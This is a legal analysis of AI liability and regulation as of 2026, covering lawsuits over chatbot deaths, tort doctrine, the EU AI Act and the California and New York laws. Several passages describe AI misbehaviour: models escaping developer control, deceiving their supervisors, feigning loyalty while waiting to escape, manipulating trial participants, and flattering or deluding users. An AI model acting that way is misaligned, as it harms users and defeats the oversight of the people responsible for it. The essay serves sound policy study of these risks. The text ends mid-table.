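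On November 12 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law and call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control among the practices they challenge. The day after the filing, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims, and Florida's request was still pending.

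These plaintiffs have advantages over Wagner. The companies are within the courts' reach, and some harm has already occurred. The nonprofits also say they had to divert money and staff from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury under the unfair competition law in 2023. The US Supreme Court, however, ruled in 2024 that a group cannot gain federal standing just by spending money to oppose something. California judges also use a more flexible test than *Winter*, under which a strong showing of harm can partly make up for a weaker legal case.

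The companies' executives have supplied some of the evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. No CERN official said anything like that about the LHC. But Amodei did not specify extinction, a date or a model, so his estimate does not show how the next model would cause a disaster. The documented hacks have clear causes, and a judge could respond to them with a narrower order, such as requiring better containment.

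Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are skeptical of attempts to sue before a disaster. But if the San Francisco case survives the early objections, the nuisance claim could require the judge to weigh the gravity of the harm against the social usefulness of the conduct, as California courts do. Courts avoided that weighing in the accelerator cases. The companies could cite their models' medical and scientific benefits, and the judge would have to decide how much weight to give an uncertain catastrophe against those benefits.

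Slowing AI development could also lead to lawsuits. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate case accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Google of illegally agreeing to slow it.

### The protesters' necessity defense

Some opponents of AI have tried to stop AI companies directly and then defend their actions in criminal court. On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, went on trial in 2026. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer planned to argue necessity.

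In California a defendant who claims necessity must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence. She must show that:

- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to herself or someone else
- she had no adequate legal alternative
- her act did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid
- she believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too
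- she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The woman who breaks a car window to save a dog can satisfy all of these. Kaufmyn had a harder case because a locked door would delay OpenAI's staff for a few hours at most and she could not say when the catastrophe would come.

The jury convicted her in June of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). She received 14 days in jail. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that her fears did not persuade the jury that breaking the law was justified. That suggests the jurors heard the argument in some form, but it is unclear whether the judge formally instructed them on necessity.

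If courts hold that nobody has standing to sue over an AI catastrophe in advance, protesters in future trials of this kind will have a better argument that they lacked a legal alternative. Prosecutors can reply that protesters could have lobbied legislators, and can now also cite the nonprofits' lawsuit.

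## Lawsuits over chatbot deaths and injuries

The lawsuits over particle accelerators failed in large part because the accelerators had not hurt anyone when people sued. Families who sue chatbot companies have already lost someone or seen a relative seriously harmed. Their claims fall under tort law, the law of injuries, where deciding fault often means comparing a danger with the burden of avoiding it.

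### The Hand formula

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that US law already requires AI developers, like everyone else, to take reasonable care not to injure people. A developer that fails to do so is negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, Judge Learned Hand put reasonable care into algebra. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

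*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users. Its maker could add a safeguard that ends a conversation and shows a crisis line when software detects signs of suicidal intent. The maker could set the safeguard to respond only to strong signs, or to weak ones too. This example uses invented figures and a value of $10 million per death.

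| | Strong signs only | Weak signs too |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build and run | $5 million | $5 million |
| Harmless conversations cut off | 10 million | 100 million |
| Cost of those at $2 each | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total burden, *B* | $25 million | $205 million |
| Deaths prevented | 10 | 12 |
| Expected loss prevented, *P* × *L* | $100 million | $120 million |

A maker that leaves out the first version is negligent. The maker does not have to go further, because reacting to weak signs costs another $180 million and prevents two more deaths, worth $20 million. For a single user, the first version costs 25 cents and removes a 1 in 10 million chance of death, worth $1. The result is the same for one user or 100 million, so nobody has to settle, as the judges in *Bridges* did, whether tiny risks add up across people.

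The result depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If each mistaken cutoff cost $10, the first version would cost $105 million and the maker could leave it out. Cutting off a person in distress might also do harm, which would count as a cost.

Hand's formula gives full weight to a remote danger, which contradicts the approval claim's fourth premise. But an injured person normally invokes the formula after the injury, and jurors rarely see it. Judges usually just ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done.

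Courts also examine only some of a defendant's choices. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking how a developer tested its model but not whether it should have released a system it poorly understood. A risky deployment could then continue without any court considering whether the risk was justified.

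### Tugboats without radios

A developer will often answer that it did what its competitors do, but a company can follow industry custom and still be negligent. In March 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings that had sent other tugs to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the tugs responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

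Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defense. Van der Merwe and his coauthors explain that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Weil is more pessimistic about holding companies liable when they do follow those standards. He thinks a developer that carries out all the standard tests is unlikely to be liable if someone then gets around the safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might not hold.

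Under *The T.J. Hooper*, plaintiffs can argue that a company was negligent even if it followed industry custom, but only if a better precaution was available. The tugboats in that case lacked working radios, which anyone could buy in 1928, whereas no reliable test is available today for whether an AI model is deceiving its developers.

### Who has to prove a safer design

Someone hurt by a product can also sue under product liability law, which concerns the product more than its maker's conduct. Plaintiffs usually plead both kinds of claim. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) has separate counts for defective design and failure to warn under each theory.

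Many states judge a design by the risk-utility test. Under the version in the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The restatement is only guidance, but Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that courts often treat it like a statute. The plaintiff has to prove there was such an alternative, much as a rejected job applicant has to prove there was a less discriminatory one.

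Many of the ChatGPT lawsuits are in California, where design defects are easier for plaintiffs to prove. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of the state's Supreme Court, a plaintiff only has to prove that the design caused her injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and it loses if the evidence is poor. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been.

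A California plaintiff can also avoid the weighing by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California courts allow the argument only where people know from everyday experience what to expect, and OpenAI could reply that nobody has settled expectations about a technology this new.

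When a jury does weigh risk and utility, it weighs those of a particular design choice, so the benefits of capable AI in general matter much less than the approval claim assumes. OpenAI could not defend a chatbot's flattery by pointing to a model's mathematical discoveries, unless the flattery contributed to those discoveries.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) discusses why it is hard to identify a safer design for a language model. An engineer can move a car's fuel tank and test the result, but retraining a model to respond differently to users in despair may also change how it answers a nurse or a novelist. The plaintiff may need access to the model to find out whether it does.

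Jurors tend to defer less to a company's decisions than judges do to an agency's. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after hearing evidence that the company had left cheap safety improvements out of the Pinto's fuel system. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

### The Character.AI settlement

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that imitate parents, girlfriends and television characters. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character Technologies, which makes the app. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes her claim that the app was defectively designed and inherently dangerous. She objected to how human the characters seemed and the lack of proper age checks, among other things.

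In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. The company had argued that its app was a service, so product liability law did not apply, and that the First Amendment protected what the chatbots wrote. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that she treated the app as a product only where the alleged defect lay in its design, not in the ideas in a conversation.

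The ruling was preliminary, and lawyers still disagree about how much it decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open and reports that the case settled before the court reached the merits. As a result, no jury weighed the app's risks against its usefulness.

### The ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a California high school student, killed himself in 2025 at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had put engagement ahead of safety. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm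 content.

If this is true, it would help the Raines under both the Hand formula and the risk-utility test. OpenAI would already have had the means to detect the danger and stop the conversation, so a safeguard would have added little cost. OpenAI could still argue that its detection software was often wrong, or that ending the conversation would have left Adam alone. It has denied responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

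On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order paused challenges to the complaints until another judge took over. In their request to group the cases, other plaintiffs had listed the features they blame:

- a memory that stores intimate details about users
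- humanlike mannerisms that suggest empathy
- flattery that mirrors and affirms users' emotions
- prompts that keep a conversation going
- constant availability, which can displace human relationships.

These features also have some value. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, and someone awake and worried at 3 a.m. may be glad to get an answer. A jury could decide that memory is worth its risks for adults but not for teenagers.

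OpenAI also disputes whether product liability law applies. It calls ChatGPT a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) finds that courts now ask whether a particular feature works like part of an ordinary product, which lets plaintiffs avoid a general argument about whether software is a product.

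Some victims never used the chatbot. One federal lawsuit concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of similar proceedings in state court. The judge refused in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling addressed only which court should hear the dispute.

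In another federal case, a widow whose husband died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

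Defenses like these could end a case before anyone evaluates the chatbot's design. Foreseeability is especially flexible. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability would seem unfair. They also think that AI companies' own warnings about misuse make it harder for the companies to argue that they couldn't have foreseen an injury.

By early December 2026, no US court appears to have applied the risk-utility test to a chatbot. The closest verdict may be one about social media addiction, which Law360's *Top Personal Injury, Med Mal News* (2026) lists among the main injury cases of the first half of the year. The verdict came from a jury, so it does not bind a court considering ChatGPT.

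### Eight states sue over safety claims

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the lawsuits and use the same outside lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main accusation is deception. The states say that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also object to the use of flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and to the collection of children's data.

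ChatGPT's usefulness is a weak defense against a claim of deception. If a company tells parents that a product is safe for a 13-year-old and it is not, the statement is misleading even if the product helps many people with their homework. The states may therefore win without a court deciding whether the benefits justified the danger. But a company could answer such a claim by advertising more honestly, without changing the product.

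Besides honest advertising, the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Texas filed a similar lawsuit later in October. Florida's earlier lawsuit includes product liability and other tort claims, as State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* notes, so a Florida court is more likely to have to judge ChatGPT's design.

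Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's pre-release testing of autonomous agents. In a letter about the hacking that resulted from such tests, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the tests until it shows that it can run them in a controlled way. The demand would put the burden of proof on the developer, but it isn't binding unless a court agrees.

### The new EU rules

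The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people reach over the internet, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would be unlikely to succeed. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. An older model can come under the new rules if its maker modifies it substantially.

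The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove negligence. Damage includes medically recognized psychological harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive does not list usefulness among the factors for deciding whether a product is defective, although a court might consider it when deciding what people are entitled to expect.

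Proving a defect inside a large AI model could be impossible for an ordinary person, and the directive helps in several ways. A court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the product obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court then presumes it. The same applies to causation. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the US hiring case, Workday has been able to keep its bias tests from the plaintiffs. Under the directive, a company that refused to disclose evidence would risk losing on whether its product was defective, though national rules on lawyers' confidentiality may still protect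 some of its tests.

### Failures that no test can find

A manufacturer escapes liability under the directive if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It is not enough for the manufacturer to show that it was unaware of the defect itself.

An AI company might invoke this defense if its model passed every available test and then did something dangerous. Courts disagreed about similar failures under the directive's 1985 predecessor. In 1995 the producer of a mineral water bottle that had exploded argued in Germany's highest civil court that no inspection could have found the fault in that bottle. The court rejected the defense because the industry knew that bottles could have such faults. In 2001 an English judge reasoned similarly about blood infected with hepatitis C before a screening test existed.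 But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defense for blood infected with HIV, because no test could have detected the virus in that donation.

Under the German and English reasoning, an AI company would have difficulty using the defense, because experts have warned publicly that a model might behave well until it detects an opportunity to misbehave. Weil describes a system that pretends to serve its users faithfully while waiting for a chance to escape human control. In a 1997 case about the defense, an adviser to the CJEU suggested that even one isolated scientific opinion about a product's danger can make the risk foreseeable. The adviser's view did not bind the court, but it is far more favorable to an injured person than the rule against "purely hypothetical" risks is to a regulator.

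The company's best answer is that individual bottles and blood donations vary, while every copy of a model is the same. Everyone knew that a few bottles were cracked, but knowing that some AI model might deceive people is different from knowing that this one does. A court could accept that distinction for a kind of failure nobody had described, but would find it harder to accept if researchers had already shown the same failure in a similar model.

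The defense also weakens over time, because the directive counts knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product. If researchers invent a better test a year after release, a company that still runs or updates the model cannot rely on what was known at launch. EU countries can remove the defense under certain conditions, and Finland and Luxembourg did not adopt it under the 1985 directive.

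### Making developers pay for near misses

US courts hold people strictly liable for some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. They must pay for harm that results from the danger, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how common the activity is. An older restatement of tort law, which many courts still follow, also includes the activity's value to the community, but a newer one leaves it out. Where courts consider that value, an AI company could use the benefits of its models as a justification defense.

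Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes, but they note that courts rarely add to the list of such activities. In 1990 Judge Richard Posner refused to add shipping a toxic chemical by rail, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. Developers who admit that they cannot reliably control a model would find it harder to argue that ordinary care is enough. Courts also seldom apply this kind of liability to dangerous goods after a company has sold them, though a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps possession of it.

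Weil wants courts to hold frontier AI developers strictly liable for harm, as they do people who use dynamite. He argues that negligence law rewards companies for following best practices, which may be inadequate because AI safety is still an unsolved technical problem. Under strict liability, a developer would have to consider whether releasing the model was worth the harm it might do, a question courts leave out in his SUV example. He answers the objection that this would slow innovation by arguing that it would do so only when the expected damages approach the benefits, and that society should want caution in those cases.

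Strict liability alone cannot deter the worst disasters. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid full damages, and no lawsuit could follow human extinction. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The court would award ordinary compensation for those injuries and add punitive damages for the uninsurable disaster that the same kind of misbehavior could have caused.

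Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, a $10 billion penalty for each near miss gives the company as much reason to be careful as a $10 trillion penalty for a catastrophe would. If near misses are only ten times as common, the same penalty is equivalent to only $100 billion for a catastrophe. Weil concedes that his proposal would do little about the most extreme risks in that case. This is a serious weakness, because a system that hides its intentions until it can succeed would produce few near misses.

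The Constitution may be a larger obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. In 2007 it said that juries may not use punitive awards to punish a company directly for injuring people outside the case. Under these rulings, patients with $5 million in injuries could hardly collect billions on behalf of everyone else. The Court has allowed some consideration of harm that nearly happened, but a court would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

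Ball doubts that tort law is the right tool. He would let AI companies and their customers divide the risk by contract, in return for a shield against tort claims, or protect companies that meet agreed best practices. The second option would reverse *The T.J. Hooper* for AI, since a whole industry could lag behind without being liable. A reader commented on his essay that contracts do not settle what a careless developer owes to a stranger. The shooting victim's widow is such a stranger. Ball suggests that the contracts could provide for bystanders, but bystanders have no part in negotiating them.

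Ball and Weil agree more about catastrophes. Ball thinks liability alone gives companies a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. He suggests technical standards or collective insurance like the nuclear industry's. If near misses prove rare, Weil would also consider requiring approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

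## How AI laws define acceptable risk

A court hearing one of the ChatGPT cases has to decide, after someone has died or been hurt, whether the company was careful enough. Legislators can settle part of that question beforehand by stating how much risk a developer may leave in place, as the EU, California and New York have tried to do. A few words in each text determine whether a developer can use its system's benefits to justify the remaining risk, and who decides whether that risk is small enough.

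### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The EU's AI Act applies its most detailed safety duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The risk that remains after these measures is called residual risk.

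The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act already required that residual risk be acceptable and that providers reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this phrase to the EU's medical device rules, which add that a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the device's balance of benefits and risks. The draft AI Act left out that qualification.

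The phrase had already caused trouble for makers of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost. A later clarification said that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put any discussion of cost in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI developers to hide their trade-offs in the same way.

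The European Parliament proposed three changes to soften the draft AI Act. Providers would reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", the residual risk would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and providers would weigh safeguards against the system's potential benefits. The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, contains only the first change.

A safeguard can be feasible and ruinously expensive, so "technically feasible" is not obviously more lenient than "as far as possible". But the phrase covers only what a provider can achieve through design and development. For the remaining risks, Article 9 requires "adequate" mitigation "where appropriate". It also does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, since most providers assess their own systems, and a regulator may disagree later.

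Paragraph 3 also confines Article 9 to risks "which may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes a danger that nobody knows how to reduce, however large. Suppose a provider finds that its model sometimes deceives the people supervising it, and no known training method stops this. The provider could argue that Article 9 does not require this risk to be acceptable. A regulator could reply that the article applies because warning customers about the deception would reduce the danger. The regulator's reading is more sensible, since the provider's would exempt the worst problems.

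### Does "acceptable" leave room for benefits?

Legal scholars disagree about whether Article 9 allows two kinds of economic reasoning. Cost-benefit analysis compares the price of a safeguard with the harm it prevents, while risk-utility analysis compares the remaining danger with the usefulness of the whole system.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Without safeguards, its mistakes would cause an expected €16 million of harm a year. The company can add three safeguards, one after another.

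| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert when data are missing | €1 million | €5 million | €11 million |
| Second program that checks the ranking | €4 million | €6 million | €5 million |
| Extra training on rare diseases | €10 million | €3 million | €2 million |

Under cost-benefit analysis, the company stops after the second safeguard, as it would under the Hand formula. If technical feasibility is the only limit, it must also add the third. Some scholars prefer a standard from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable", which would require the third safeguard unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Paying €10 million to prevent €3 million of harm might or might not be grossly disproportionate.

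Unlike these approaches, risk-utility analysis would count the patients whom the software helps. If the software prevented €50 million of harm a year by getting urgent cases to a doctor sooner, a residual risk of €5 million would look acceptable. The same residual risk might be unacceptable in software that only decides which employees get a bonus.

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis point out that legislators dropped "as far as possible" and that supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated aims. A company that had to buy the third safeguard might withdraw a useful product. Some supporters would go further and use a two-step test. The provider would first add every safeguard whose benefit outweighs its expense and any loss of usefulness, then weigh the residual risk against the system's value to society.

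The legal scholar Martin Ebers rejects the second step, arguing that the Act aims to prevent risks and does not directly consider how useful a system is. The drafting history supports him, because Article 9 does not mention benefits, although the medical device rules do and Parliament had proposed that Article 9 should too. The case for counting the cost of individual safeguards is stronger, since the Act asks for "appropriate" measures and a provider can always add another safeguard. If courts accepted the two-step test, the approval claim's first premise would hold for high-risk AI in Europe, and a very useful system could be allowed a larger risk.

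Either kind of analysis would be difficult because Article 9 also covers fundamental rights, which have no agreed price. Reducing a hiring model's bias may require collecting more personal data, so a provider may have to trade equality against privacy. A provider could also test several measures of fairness and report the one on which its model does best. Providers that follow official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. But the standards are unlikely to specify how much bias or how many misranked patients are acceptable for a particular use, so courts may have to decide.

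### Reviewing how the provider decided

One proposal, based on the business judgment rule in corporate law, would limit what the court could then examine. Under that rule, a court will usually not hold directors liable for a decision that turns out badly, such as building a factory that fails and loses money, provided they acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest.

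The argument for extending this rule to Article 9 relies on psychology. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand and to judge decisions by their results. A judge may therefore find it hard to believe that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. Providers who expect this might become overcautious and abandon useful systems.

Under the proposal, regulators and courts would ask whether the provider had judged the risk acceptable in good faith and on enough information, but they would not judge the risk themselves. A provider that had picked only flattering measures of fairness would fail the good-faith requirement. To decide whether the provider had enough information, they would look at its records and at whether its internal organization got the relevant facts to the people in charge.

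Shareholders choose to invest, can spread their money across companies and can replace the directors. A patient whom the software ranks last has none of these protections. The proposal acknowledges that Article 9 exists to protect outsiders, but it treats hindsight as equally dangerous in both settings. That danger is real, yet judges could guard against it by considering only the evidence available when the provider decided, without having to accept the provider's conclusion. Hindsight is no reason for leniency when a regulator examines a system before anything has gone wrong.

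If a court adopted the proposal, a company could knowingly accept a 1 percent chance of a disaster and win its case with good records. The US Supreme Court deferred to a public agency's predictions in *Baltimore Gas*, but under the proposal a court would defer to a company that profits from its own decision.

### Bans with and without balancing

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices outright, including using AI for some kinds of social scoring and indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases. A company that built such a database could not defend it by showing how many criminals it had helped to catch, because legislators already weighed the benefits against the harms when they wrote the ban.

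For police use of live facial recognition in public places, Article 5 combines a ban with a proportionality test. The ban covers remote identification of people by any biometric feature, including the way they walk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a country may pass a law allowing the police to use such systems for three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
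- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the use must be "strictly necessary" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in an emergency, when the police have 24 hours to request approval. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, and two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

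The assessment covers the seriousness and likelihood of the harm the police want to prevent. It also covers the number of people the cameras will affect, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The British judges in *Bridges* declined to consider that number. The South Wales watchlists would be far too broad for the EU exceptions, which generally require a specific target.

In 2026 the EU added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A system intended for this purpose is illegal however good its safeguards are. A general image generator is illegal only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that adequate measures match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such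 output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The ban therefore allows some residual risk in general-purpose products.

### What applies after the 2026 amendments

The same amendments postponed Article 9, which would otherwise have begun to apply in August 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
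| Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Article 9, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 9, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

At the end of 2026, no provider yet has a legal duty under Article 9 to keep its residual risk acceptable, so the dispute over what "acceptable" means remains theoretical.

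A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The exemption rewards companies that release a product just before the deadline, but it may not last long because developers tend to update AI systems often.

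The EU justified the delay by saying technical standards and national regulators were not ready, which would have made compliance too expensive. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argued that the Commission should have provided guidance and resources for enforcement instead of reopening the law. It also criticized the Commission for relying heavily on discussions with industry.

### Developers that set their own limits

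A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is not automatically a high-risk system. Separate rules require the developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code, and Meta refused.

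Under the Code, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code does not set an acceptable probability of disaster. The criteria cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer explains which risks it would accept, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may develop, release or use the model only if the risks meet those criteria.

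For example, a developer might define a lower tier for models that help beginners write simple malware and a higher one for models that can break into well-defended networks unaided. It might decide that a higher-tier model is acceptable only if access is limited to vetted customers. A competitor could decide that such a model is acceptable for everyone to use if it has a filter against suspicious requests. Both could follow the Code if they justified their choices.

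The developer thus chooses the limit and decides whether its model has stayed within it. The main check is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers must send it their safety frameworks. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and it could argue that a developer's criteria were too lax to satisfy the Act itself. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

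### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a cyberattack with mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The same rule would have applied to a developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of where people used them.

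SB 1047 did not define "unreasonable". In US negligence law, a risk has traditionally been unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct, so a developer could have defended a release by pointing to its benefits. The term is stricter in the chemicals law that EPA used against asbestos, because since 2016 EPA has had to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost.

The difference could have decided a case. For the earlier deployment, with benefits worth 50 and a 1 percent chance of a loss of 1,000, the negligence approach would favor release, but a court that ignored the benefits could still have found the risk unreasonable. Even on the first reading, SB 1047 would have made courts judge the decision to release a model, which they seldom do in ordinary negligence cases.

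A year later California enacted a weaker law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The fine for breaking the law is up to $1 million per violation.

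SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its published framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that publishes a lenient framework and follows it is therefore in compliance, while a competitor that promises strict limits and exceeds them may be fined. This gives developers a reason to promise little. It also means a court enforcing SB 53 may never have to decide whether a release was justified.

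The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended version drops the prohibition and mostly requires disclosure, as SB 53 does, though developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

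| | Limit on release | Status |
|---|---|---|
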